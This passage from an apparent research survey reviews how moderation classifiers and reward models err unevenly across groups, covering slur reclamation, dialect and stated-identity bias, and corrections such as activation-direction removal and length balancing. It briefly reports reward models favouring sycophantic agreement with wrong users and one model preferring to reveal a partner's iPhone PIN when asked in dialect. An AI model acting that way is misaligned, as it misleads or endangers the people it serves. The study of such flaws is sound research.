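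Chance and Chang tested four guard models (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) on 300 posts, with Perspective for comparison. There were 100 posts each with the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word (a slur for women). People from the communities concerned had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory, and about 59% were reclaimed.

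No system agreed well with the communities, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Across all posts, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where the best model reached 0.04 and nearly all the others were below zero.

Guard models as a class did no better than general-purpose models. WildGuard flagged every post with a reclaimed slur and almost every post with a derogatory one, though its developers built it to check requests to chatbots rather than social media posts. Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates.

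*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) took its labels from 21 annotators who belonged to the communities, but their low agreement makes the labels uncertain. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. The models also did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, so part of the difference in their performance between slurs may come from the labels.

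The annotators also said whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group, and if the author didn't. Perspective's scores were closer to their answers for outsiders, except for the b-word. When the right decision depends on whether the author belongs to the group, a classifier given only the text will be wrong for either members or outsiders, whatever its threshold.

Chance and Chang then tried to correct the models with written definitions. For ShieldGemma, they added a statement to its hate speech policy that reclaimed language isn't a violation. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the decreases were almost equal, at 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones. For the b-word, the decrease was larger for derogatory posts (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02).

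ShieldGemma's F1 for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any model. However, 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a system that labelled every post as reclaimed would score 0.74. Chance and Chang attribute the gain to ShieldGemma flagging less overall, and they warn that the new policy makes it more likely to miss real attacks. The change therefore looks much like raising the threshold for flagging a post.

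The other models received the definitions in their prompts. F1 rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. Most of Gemma 2's label changes were correct, but a model that switched posts from derogatory to reclaimed at random would also be right more often than not. Accuracy is stronger evidence: with the definitions, only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat the 59% accuracy of labeling every post reclaimed, so their gains probably came from more than flagging fewer posts.

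Chance and Chang could not add a definition to Llama Guard 3 or WildGuard. The general-purpose models they tested are also old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may make better use of such instructions.

### Snapshots and before-and-after evidence

Most of these audits measure a system at only one time, so they can't show whether a correction reduced errors or exchanged one kind for another. For example, an audit might find that a classifier wrongly flags 20% of benign posts about a group and misses 40% of attacks on it. If those rates used to be 40% and 20%, a correction may have exchanged false flags for misses. If they used to be 40% and 60%, both have improved.

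*Lost in Moderation* repeated two of its three experiments after about three months and got consistent results. This makes it less likely that the errors were temporary, but none of the services is known to have changed in between, so the repetition doesn't show how corrections affect the errors.

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a log of changes or letting users stay on an older version. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) compared scores from different dates and found no announcement that could explain the differences. According to Hartmann and colleagues, a later version of Perspective reclassified about 10,000 texts in one widely used test set from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 in the other direction, and the number of texts classified as toxic fell by 49%. The update also changed the order of 37 language models in a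 public toxicity ranking, although the models' answers had not changed.

Because both versions scored the same texts, the difference must come from the classifier. But the totals don't show whether the update removed false flags or created misses. To find out, researchers could have people label a sample of the texts that the two versions classified differently and note which groups those texts mention. They wouldn't need to label the other texts to count the errors gained and lost, since both versions classified those the same way.

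OpenAI trained its moderation service on template sentences much like those Dixon and colleagues used for testing, but error rates are available only from after that training. When Proebsting and colleagues ran the service on such sentences, the false positive rate was between 0 and 0.1 times the overall rate for seven of the nine groups, but 1.83 times the overall rate for straight people and 3.59 times for LGBT people.

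The ratio for LGBT people could have risen without any new errors, because a group's ratio also rises when the overall FPR falls. If nine groups of equal size each have an FPR of 10%, every ratio is 1. If training then lowers the rate to zero for eight of them and leaves the ninth at 10%, the overall FPR falls to 1.1% and the ninth group's ratio rises to 9, though its members are no worse off than before. Distinguishing this from a real error shift requires the group's own FPR from before the training.

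Platforms sometimes move errors on purpose. In 2020 Facebook reweighted its hate speech detection to prioritize attacks on some groups over attacks on others. Comparing the number of posts removed before and after such a change can show that the system acts differently, but not how many violating posts it now leaves up. The number may also have changed because users posted different things or the written rules changed. A platform could avoid these problems by running the old and new versions on the same random sample of labelled posts and counting wrongful removals and missed violations for each group. Outsiders usually can't do this because they no longer have access to the old version.

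Updating a moderation model can also cause unintended errors. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites a warning about catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses some of what it had learned as it adapts to new policies or threats. It recommends continuous monitoring, with separate checks for each category of content.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which preserves at least part of the baseline for comparisons after the service closes. Researchers can run a replacement on the same texts and, where those texts have reliable labels, count the errors it removes and the new ones it makes.

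## How group errors appear in reward models

A reward model makes an error when it gives the worse of two answers the higher score. To find out whether these errors affect some groups more than others, an auditor has to sort the pairs of answers by the group that each answer, or the question, belongs to.

### Errors on pairs of answers

Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2019), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, adapted the fairness measures for classifiers to rankings. Their basic measure is the accuracy on pairs where the better item belongs to group i and the worse one to group j:

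$$A_{i>j} = P(\text{better item scores higher} \mid \text{better item in } i,\ \text{worse item in } j).$$

For a reward model, the comparisons are only between answers to the same prompt. If some answers are marked (they mention a group or use its dialect) and others are unmarked, there are four accuracies to check.

| Better answer | Worse answer | What low accuracy means |
|---|---|---|
| Marked | Marked | The model can't tell good marked answers from bad ones |
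| Unmarked | Unmarked | The model can't tell good unmarked answers from bad ones |
| Marked | Unmarked | Marked answers lose when they should win |
| Unmarked | Marked | Marked answers win when they should lose |

The two kinds of mixed pair correspond to a classifier's two error rates. Surana's BPSN and BNSP scores are also accuracies on mixed pairs, but the task is to pick the more toxic text instead of the better one.

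If a marked and an unmarked answer are equally good, ranking either one higher is not an error, but over many such pairs each kind should rank higher about half the time. Narasimhan and colleagues also define a measure of how often one group's items outrank another's, regardless of quality. For reward models, this measure is a test of bias only if the answers match in quality.

Measuring a reward model's accuracy only within groups can miss a bias entirely. Suppose the model takes one point off every marked answer. Two marked answers keep their order because both lose a point, but a marked answer always loses to an equally good unmarked one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports this pattern in human judges who compared people's ages. Some judges consistently overestimated men's ages relative to women's. Judges with a stronger bias made more errors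 when comparing a man with a woman, but the bias had no apparent effect on their errors when comparing two men or two women.

Mixed pairs are therefore more informative, but their labels may be worse. Narasimhan and colleagues observed that raters are sometimes less accurate and consistent when they compare items from different groups. Their example is a video site where sports fans rate sports videos and cooks rate cooking shows, and few people can judge one against the other.

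### Stated identity

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) tests how reward models react when an answer begins with a statement such as "I am a woman." It measures auto-influence, which is how often an answer with one such prefix scores higher than the same answer with another. It also measures cross-influence, which is how much accuracy changes when the better and the worse answer get different prefixes.

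One of their reward models was trained on legal advice from Reddit, using upvotes to indicate which answers people preferred. Without prefixes, it ranked 79% of answer pairs correctly. When the same answer was compared with itself under different prefixes, the version with "I am a woman" scored higher than the version with no prefix 98.8% of the time, and higher than the version with "I am a man" 90.5% of the time. The table shows how the prefixes affected accuracy.

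| Prefix on the better answer | Prefix on the worse answer | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | "I am a woman." | −18.0 |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | −9.2 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a woman." | −0.1 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | +5.8 |
| "I am a woman." | None | +9.0 |

When both answers had the same prefix, accuracy hardly changed, so a test within one group would have found nothing.

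The 98.8% win rate exaggerates the effect, because even a tiny bonus decides a comparison between otherwise identical answers. The change in accuracy is a better measure of the bonus's size, because the bonus must outweigh a real difference in quality to change which answer wins. It did so in nearly a quarter of the pairs that the model had ordered correctly. A model trained on human resources questions did worse, and its accuracy fell to 47%, below chance, when the better answer included "I am a man" and the worse one included "I am a woman".

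The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on Reddit data favoured "woman" over "man", and usually "black" over "hispanic" over "white". Models trained on Anthropic's preference data, where the answers are machine-written, preferred answers with no prefix and tended to favour "white" over "black". The underlying language models had differing preferences before training on the Reddit data made them similar. Kumar and colleagues conclude that most of the bias comes from the preference data, and they reduced it by adding random prefixes to that data.

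Chatbots rarely begin an answer by stating a race or gender, so these figures show how sensitive the models are, not how often they err in use. The models also read both answers together, whereas most reward models score each answer separately, and this difference may affect the results. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked general-purpose language models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models showed stronger bias against African American English when they saw a tweet next to its mainstream version than when they rated each alone, though this pattern was not consistent in every version of Llama tested.

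### When the impossibility theorem applies

The conflict between calibration and equal error rates also applies to mixed pairs if we replace "the text is violating" with "the marked answer is better". The base rate is then the share of mixed pairs in which judges prefer the marked answer. The score is the probability that the reward model assigns to that outcome, σ(r_marked − r_unmarked).

Suppose judges compare answers in two dialects with answers in mainstream English. They prefer the dialect answer in 300 of 1,000 pairs for the first dialect and 100 of 1,000 for the second, the same base rates as in the earlier example with violating texts. Suppose also that, for both dialects, a reward model is right in 80% of the cases where it picks the dialect answer and overlooks 20% of the better dialect answers. When the mainstream answer is better, the model must then wrongly pick the dialect answer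 in 8.6% of pairs for the first dialect and 2.2% for the second. By the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, an imperfect model's probabilities also can't be calibrated for both dialects and have equal average errors.

For mixed pairs, a single dialect is enough to create a conflict. Narasimhan and colleagues propose that a model should be equally accurate whichever group the better item comes from. Let p be the base rate, x the average probability the model gives the marked answer when it is worse, and y the average when it is better. Calibration requires (1 − p)x + py = p. Equal average errors on the two kinds of mixed pair require x = 1 − y. Together these give

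$$x\,(1-2p) = 0,$$

so either the model predicts perfectly or judges prefer the marked answer exactly half the time. If they prefer it in 30% of pairs, a calibrated but imperfect model must make larger errors, on average, when the marked answer is better.

In practice, nearly equalizing the accuracies may have little effect on overall performance. Narasimhan and colleagues ranked the Wikipedia comments from Dixon and colleagues by toxicity. Toxic comments made up 55% of those containing "gay" and 9% of the others. The accuracies on the two kinds of mixed pair differed by 10 points. Weighting the training data to balance the labels reduced the difference to 1.4 points, and the overall AUC stayed at 0.97. They didn't test whether the scores remained calibrated.

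When a reward model compares two answers from the same group, its accuracy can differ between groups because people disagree more about some groups' answers. If 90% of judges agree on each pair in one group and 70% in another, even a model that predicts these percentages perfectly will match a single judge's choice only 90% of the time in the first group and 70% in the second. Base rates can't force this gap. If an auditor puts the two marked answers in random order and asks whether the first is better, the base rate is 50% in every group.

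The theorem applies in its original form when developers use a score threshold to filter training data. *TableGPT-R1* (2025) trained a language model to work with tables, keeping only examples whose answers scored at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Like a moderation classifier, such a filter can make two kinds of error, which here are keeping bad answers and discarding good ones. If one group's prompts have a larger share of good answers, calibrated scores can't have equal average errors for both groups. This kind of calibration doesn't apply to ordinary reward model scores, because Bradley-Terry training doesn't tie any score to a probability that an answer is good.

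### Scores that shift for a whole prompt

A prompt-wide shift adds the same amount c(x) to the score of every answer to a prompt x. It doesn't change which of those answers the model prefers, because only differences between scores matter. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that the best policy also stays the same. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference policy, the best policy gives answer y the probability

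$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

The shift multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels. So a reward model could score every answer to questions in one dialect three points lower, and the ideal policy would still answer those questions exactly as before.

A shift does affect filtering across prompts, and it can remove pairs whose order is correct. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a tool for preparing training data, keeps a pair only if an AI judge scores the preferred answer above a threshold and the rejected one below it. With a threshold of 0.7, it would keep a pair with scores of 0.75 and 0.60. It would drop that pair if the judge scored both answers 0.1 lower, because the preferred answer would fall below the threshold, or 0.15 higher, because the rejected answer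 would rise above it.

Much of the variation in real reward scores comes from differences between prompts. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) examined six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the models' scores, but almost none of the variation in human ratings. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of answers in one half of another dataset, HelpSteer, kept 46% to 60% in HelpSteer2.

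An obvious remedy, subtracting each prompt's average score, can also remove useful information about quality. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated this average from 12 separately generated answers per prompt, subtracted it, and kept the top 30% of HelpSteer answers. The average human rating of the kept answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The largest drop erased about three-quarters of that model's advantage over picking answers at random. Human ratings in HelpSteer differ between prompts, so part of what was subtracted reflected real differences in quality.

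A developer who wants to treat groups equally faces the same difficulty. If the answers to one group's questions score lower, the reward model may be biased against those questions, or the answers may really be worse. Subtracting each group's average score removes both the bias and any real difference in average quality.

Accuracy on pairs doesn't show how well a reward model compares answers to different prompts. In a training experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, a model trained only on differences within prompts ordered 76.1% of pairs correctly, while a model that also learned each prompt's average rating ordered 75.3% correctly. But when both models filtered answers from many prompts, people had rated the first model's selection 0.12 points lower than the second's.

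### What a gap in average reward shows

In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (March 2025), Song, Yao and colleagues published a benchmark that compares average rewards between groups. They wanted it to account for different groups asking different questions, which tests that only swap "he" and "she" can't do. Their groups are eight academic disciplines, including physics, economics and computer science. Each prompt gives a paper's title and asks for an abstract, and the answer is the paper's real abstract. They collected 2,000 of these pairs per discipline and scored them with eight reward models.

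In each of the eight models, average scores differed significantly between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of disciplines. With 16,000 abstracts, however, even small differences are statistically significant. The published statistics imply that discipline accounted for between 3% and 18% of the variation in scores, depending on the model.

Song and colleagues interpret the gaps as unfairness because they assume that expert-written abstracts are equally good in every field. But the benchmark has only one answer per title, so it doesn't test whether a model picks the right answer for physicists or economists. Score shifts that apply equally to every answer to a prompt could account for the gaps entirely. The gaps would matter mainly if a developer used the scores to filter abstracts from all fields together.

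They also report that the best reward models are the fairest, measuring unfairness as the largest gap between two disciplines divided by the model's average reward. This ratio depends on the zero point of the model's scale. If the averages for two disciplines are 2 and 3, the gap is 40% of the mean. Adding 10 to every score reduces it to 8% without changing any preferences. One model in the benchmark has a gap of −112% because its average reward is negative.

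The F-statistic, which compares variation between disciplines with variation within them, doesn't have this problem. By that measure, Nemotron-4-340B had the second-largest disparity of the eight models, although it ranked first on RewardBench, a widely used test of accuracy on answer pairs.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compares groups in a way that avoids this problem. It had seven reward models score the possible answers to opinion survey questions, then converted the scores for each question into percentages, which cancels any prompt-wide shift. The percentages matched some groups' opinions better than others', and the order of the groups was similar across models. They most closely matched the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education.

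### Biases that cancel out

The link between a reward model's quality and its bias also depends on the type of bias. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models, including some language models trained with DPO, on StereoSet, which pairs stereotypes with their opposites. Among the 24 models with RewardBench results, higher-ranked models were less likely to prefer stereotypes about race and religion (correlations of 0.56 and 0.52). For gender, the correlation ran the other way (−0.37) but could be due to chance. The correlations for race and religion disappeared among models built on the same base model family, so the choice of base model may explain them better than quality does.

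Averaging over several traits hid much of the bias. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B preferred the sentence that contradicted the stereotype in 49% of all pairs, which looks neutral, but the figure was 36% for gender, 42% for profession, 57% for race and 60% for religion.

Two tests of the same trait can also give different results. WinoGender pairs sentences about people at work that differ only in their pronouns, and the reward model ArmoRM chose the female version over the male one 51% of the time. On StereoSet's gender pairs, it chose the stereotype 67% of the time, the highest share among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in depth. StereoSet's sentences differ in more than a pronoun, so the two tests may measure different things.

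InternLM2-7B seemed to avoid stereotypes, but it also preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. When the researchers added an instruction to continue the text, that share fell to about 13%. The model's choice of sentences that contradicted the stereotype also fell, from 59% to 45%, so rewording the test was enough to shift the model from avoiding stereotypes to mildly favouring them.

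### African American Language

The dialect study by Mire and colleagues used software to translate 1,843 answer pairs from RewardBench into African American Language. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated pairs, by 1 to 7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The average drop was 4 points, or about 74 more pairs ranked in the wrong order.

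Some of these errors could matter for safety. One model preferred a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but preferred the answer "1234" when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

On average, all 17 models also scored answers in mainstream English higher than their translations into African American Language, and the dialect of the question made little difference. For Eurus-RM-7B, the effect size of this preference was 0.96 when the question was in mainstream English and 0.85 when it was in African American Language.

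The results were mixed on 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets. Six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the dialect version higher, and two showed no clear difference. One possible reason is that the reward models give awkward text lower scores. The software applies fixed rules, and speakers of the dialect in an earlier study rated part of its output only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. But the tweets are a poor test too, because they don't answer a question and the models had to score them with an empty prompt.

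Awkward translations could also explain part of the drop in accuracy. Researchers could separate the effects of dialect and awkwardness by making mainstream text equally awkward and checking whether accuracy falls as much. Mire and colleagues also assume that the better answer is still better after translation.

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in mainstream English and in African American English, each followed by the same correct answer. Eight of the models scored the two dialects significantly differently overall, and in all ten, which dialect scored higher depended on the type of problem. On average, algorithm problems scored 0.43 points higher in mainstream English, while logic and planning problems scored 0.08 and 0.14 points higher in African American English. The difference for maths was not significant. All the effects were small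 relative to the spread of the scores.

Further training could also reverse the direction of the gap. One reward model from the research institute AI2, built on a base Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scored mainstream problems 0.41 points higher than dialect problems. Another, built on an instruction-tuned version, scored dialect problems 0.19 points higher. The two reward models may use different scales, so only the change of direction is meaningful.

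Elle changed the wording of the problem and kept the answer the same, so these differences are between prompts. Shifting the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount could produce every one of them, so they don't show that any model would misrank two answers to a question in the dialect. They would still matter for filtering. If a developer tried to correct them by giving every dialect prompt a fixed bonus, the gap would shrink for algorithm problems but grow for logic and planning problems, where the dialect already scores higher.

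## What happens when a reward model's bias is corrected

Most published corrections to reward models target stylistic features such as length, and few of their tests sort answers by group. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 of these corrections and found none with enough evidence to show whether it had removed a bias or only moved it. This is partly because some corrections do well on fixed test sets but worse once developers optimise a policy against the new scores, although errors can move on fixed test sets too.

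### Random identity statements

The most direct evidence about groups comes from Kumar and colleagues. They had found bias in how reward models score answers that begin with statements such as "I am a woman," and they tried to correct it. For every pair of answers in the training data, they added three copies with randomly chosen prefixes. They kept the original labels because they assumed a prefix wouldn't change which answer people prefer. In the copies, a given prefix was equally likely to appear on the better or the worse answer, so it didn't help predict the label.

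The correction largely worked. When the same answer appeared with two different stated identities, the new model, built on Llama 2 7B, chose each about half the time. Putting different prefixes on the better and worse answers changed accuracy much less than before, and accuracy on ordinary answers stayed about the same.

But the model now strongly favored answers with no prefix, which the uncorrected models had ranked lowest on the Reddit data. Kumar and colleagues see this as a sign of robustness, because the model has become better at telling necessary from superfluous information. It could also be a penalty on stating any identity, in which case the correction replaced a bias between groups with a bias against anyone who mentions their group. Such a penalty might not affect all groups equally, since people may be more likely to mention their race or gender when it sets them apart.

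Win rates can't show how large any such penalty is, but the small changes in accuracy suggest that it is usually too weak to outweigh a real difference in quality. Researchers could learn more by starting answers with an irrelevant sentence that isn't about identity, such as "I am typing this on my phone." If the model marks that down just as much, it is penalising filler in general. They could also use questions where identity matters, such as a request for advice from women who have worked on building sites, for which a robust model shouldn't mark down "I am a woman."

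Kumar and colleagues also tested a trait that the correction hadn't targeted. They trained a model with random statements about race as prefixes and tested it with statements about gender, then did the reverse. In both cases the prefixes affected accuracy much less than in the uncorrected model, though more than in a model trained on the matching statements. The correction helped with the untargeted trait, but all the statements were short sentences beginning "I am", so the model may have just learned to ignore openings of that form. The experiment didn't cover identities that show through a name or a dialect.

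An easier approach is to leave the reward model unchanged and specify in the prompt whose preferences to follow. Elle tried this with the opinion survey questions described earlier and found that it wasn't enough to overcome the models' biases toward some groups' views.

### Removing a direction from the activations

It is also possible to correct a reward model without retraining it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this for five existing models by editing their activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. The model calculates its reward from the final set of activations, a long list of numbers h. The correction works as follows:

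1. Collect texts with and without the unwanted feature. For hedging, the researchers paired answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" with direct versions of the same answers.
2. Average the activations for each kind of text, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p.
3. Whenever the model scores an answer, subtract the part of h that lies along p:

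$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

With α = 1, this removes the direction completely. For example, suppose h has only two numbers, the first of which measures hedging, and the reward is the second number minus the first. A correct but hedged answer with h = (2, 5) gets a reward of 3, which is less than the 4 for a wrong but direct answer with h = (0, 4). Removing the hedging direction changes the correct answer's activations to (0, 5) and raises its reward to 5, while the wrong answer's reward stays at 4. With α = 1.5, the correct answer's activations would become (−1, 5) and its reward would be 6, so hedging would now increase the reward.

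Before the correction, hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Afterwards, the effect was between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one in 26.5% of comparisons before the correction and 68.1% after it.

Some errors became more common after the correction. Fein and colleagues say that a correct answer should score at least as high when it is direct as when it is hedged. On questions they could answer, the four newer models scored the hedged version higher in at most 15% of comparisons before the correction and in 24% to 45% after it, depending on the model and dataset. Fein and colleagues still count the result as an improvement, partly because the models favour direct answers more strongly when they know the answer.

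The best value of α differs between models. In a related test, the researchers added a confidence label (low, medium or high) to correct answers. They measured the correlation between the label a model scored highest and whether the model could identify the correct answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, full removal lowered it from 0.27 to 0.10, while removing half raised it to 0.33. A preference for confidence can contain useful information, which full removal may discard.

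In some models, but not all, removing directions also reduced position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in a list of options. On multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, but hardly changed for Skywork-Llama-8B, going from 7.6 to 7.7.

### The cost in accuracy

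The corrections had little effect on overall accuracy. On RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and stayed at 70.1% with the hedging correction. Combining several corrections also gave 69.3%. Among the newer models, the largest drop was 1.9 points.

Fein and colleagues accepted a correction if they could rule out a loss of five points or more. That margin is too loose to protect a particular group, since even the 4-point drop that Mire and colleagues found for African American Language would fall within it. A correction that hurt accuracy only on a small group's questions would also barely change the overall average.

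Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in the size of the scores. In one of the Skywork models, the hedging correction shrank the average score difference between preferred and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2, while accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

Fein and colleagues didn't measure errors for any demographic group, although at least one of their models, Skywork-Qwen-8B, has a bias they could have tracked. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) used this model to score identical answers to prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. The scores were systematically higher when the person was white or male. Removing a direction for length or hedging could increase or decrease this difference, because the subtraction affects every text whose activations have a component along p, whatever the cause.

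### Biases that resist removal

The method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question and checked whether the reward models favoured agreeing with it. On questions from the BigBench collection, removing the agreement direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced agreement with right suggestions from 57.0% to 16.8% on questions the model would have got wrong on its own. AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse on maths questions, where agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89% and agreement with right ones fell from 96% to 28%.

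The likely reason is that the models represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way, so a correction that removes agreement as a whole also removes the helpful kind. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations to tell the two kinds apart had an AUC of only 0.49 to 0.77.

Fein and colleagues also classify model style as resistant to correction. They measured whether rewards rise when an answer resembles a particular language model's typical writing. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but reached 0.37 between the smallest Skywork model's rewards and the style of Qwen2.5-7B. The evidence that this bias resists correction is weaker than for sycophancy, because removing a single direction reduced a style classifier's accuracy to near chance in four of the five reward models.

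Other methods may work when removing a direction doesn't. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to separate the information that should determine the reward from the information that shouldn't. The model's scores were substantially less sensitive to length and sycophancy than those of strong alternatives. Length and sycophancy are features of the answers, so these tests don't show what happens to errors on different groups.

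### Overcorrecting for length

Reward models used to favour long answers, and developers have since curated their training data to prevent this. Fein and colleagues found that newer models often make the opposite mistake. On maths problems, they compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with a correct answer of about 171 words, and then with a version of the correct answer that a language model had expanded to about 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer before and after the length direction was removed.

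| Reward model | Short correct answer, before | Short correct answer, after | Long correct answer, before | Long correct answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

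AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest accuracy gap, scoring 25 points lower when the correct answer was long. Removing the length direction recovered most of that loss. In DeBERTa, the same method removed a preference for long answers, and accuracy on problems with long correct answers fell from 83.7% to about chance. The earlier score had come from choosing the longer text, and DeBERTa could never distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones on these problems.

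Fein and colleagues attribute the new bias to the effort to remove the old one. This is plausible, but they had no versions of the newer models from before the data curation to compare with. The expanded answers may also be worse in ways other than length. On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of questions, all the newer models still tended to give longer answers higher scores (correlations of 0.27 to 0.47), so the length penalty found on maths problems may not apply to every kind of question.

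*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained with and without a length correction. It uses WebGPT, a collection of answers to open-ended questions, and the language model Vicuna-7B. One correction, length balancing, adjusts the training pairs so that the better answer is longer as often as it is shorter. Another, ODIN, learns separate scores for quality and length and discards the length score. The paper also proposes an adaptive method, which keeps both scores and weights length according to the question.

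| Training method | Accuracy | Error rate when people chose the shorter answer | Error rate when people chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

These two error rates correspond to the ones for pairs of one marked and one unmarked answer, but here each pair has a longer and a shorter answer. The figures for standard training imply that people chose the longer answer in about 59% of pairs. At that rate, length balancing would correct about 110 errors in 1,000 pairs and add almost 150, even though it changed the correlation between length and reward from 0.51 to −0.11.

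Bu and colleagues argue that length balancing fails because some questions call for long answers. Their data fit this explanation but don't establish it. The researchers sorted pairs by which answer people chose, and people may have chosen a longer answer for its content. The adaptive method moved fewer errors than the other two methods, but errors on pairs where people chose the longer answer still rose by 11 points. Its gain in overall accuracy disappeared with two other language models, including Llama 3 8B, where accuracy fell from 64.5% to 63.3%.

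Bu and colleagues didn't measure errors by demographic group. A length correction could affect groups differently if their questions call for answers of different lengths, or if an answer needs more words to explain something unfamiliar to most readers.

Length can also be linked with sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't, after controlling for the model and the question. A correction that raises the scores of shorter answers could therefore also favour sycophantic ones.

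### Equalising the margins

In *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to correct biases together rather than one at a time. They had noticed that a standard reward model scored answers in helpfulness data much higher than answers in harmlessness data, and they regard such gaps as a general form of unfairness. Their correction doesn't require knowing which group or category an answer belongs to.

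It uses the margin a of each training pair, which is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. One measure of how evenly the margins are spread over n pairs is Jain's index, originally developed for sharing out resources such as network capacity:

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i a_i^2}.$$

The fairness measure equals 1 when all the margins are the same. In one version of the method, called fairness regularisation, training rewards the model both for predicting people's choices and for scoring high on a measure like this. A second version multiplies the usual training loss by a power of the fairness measure.

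Accuracy stayed almost the same, at 78.1% on RewardBench with standard training, 78.4% with the first version and 77.5% with the second. The gap in scores between the two kinds of data also narrowed. It isn't obvious why, because adding three points to the score of every answer about harmlessness wouldn't change any of the margins, or therefore the fairness measure.

Equal margins can also conflict with calibration. If 90% of people prefer one answer in the first pair and 60% in the second, the Bradley-Terry model gives margins of 2.2 and 0.4. Jain's index for these two correct margins is 0.68. To raise it to 1, the reward model would have to become overconfident about the second pair, underconfident about the first, or both. If people disagree more about some groups' answers, pushing the margins to be equal would distort the predictions for those groups in particular.

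Ouyang and colleagues looked at social groups using CrowS-Pairs, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other, covering nine types of bias. The standard model tended to score the more stereotypical sentences higher, and both corrected models had smaller differences. But the paper reports only the distributions of scores. A difference can shrink because all the scores have moved closer together, even if the model still scores the more stereotypical sentence higher just as often. It would be more informative to report how often this happens for each type of bias, since opposite biases can cancel in an average, as Ghazaryan and Dönmez found for race and gender.

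### Rewards built from a rubric

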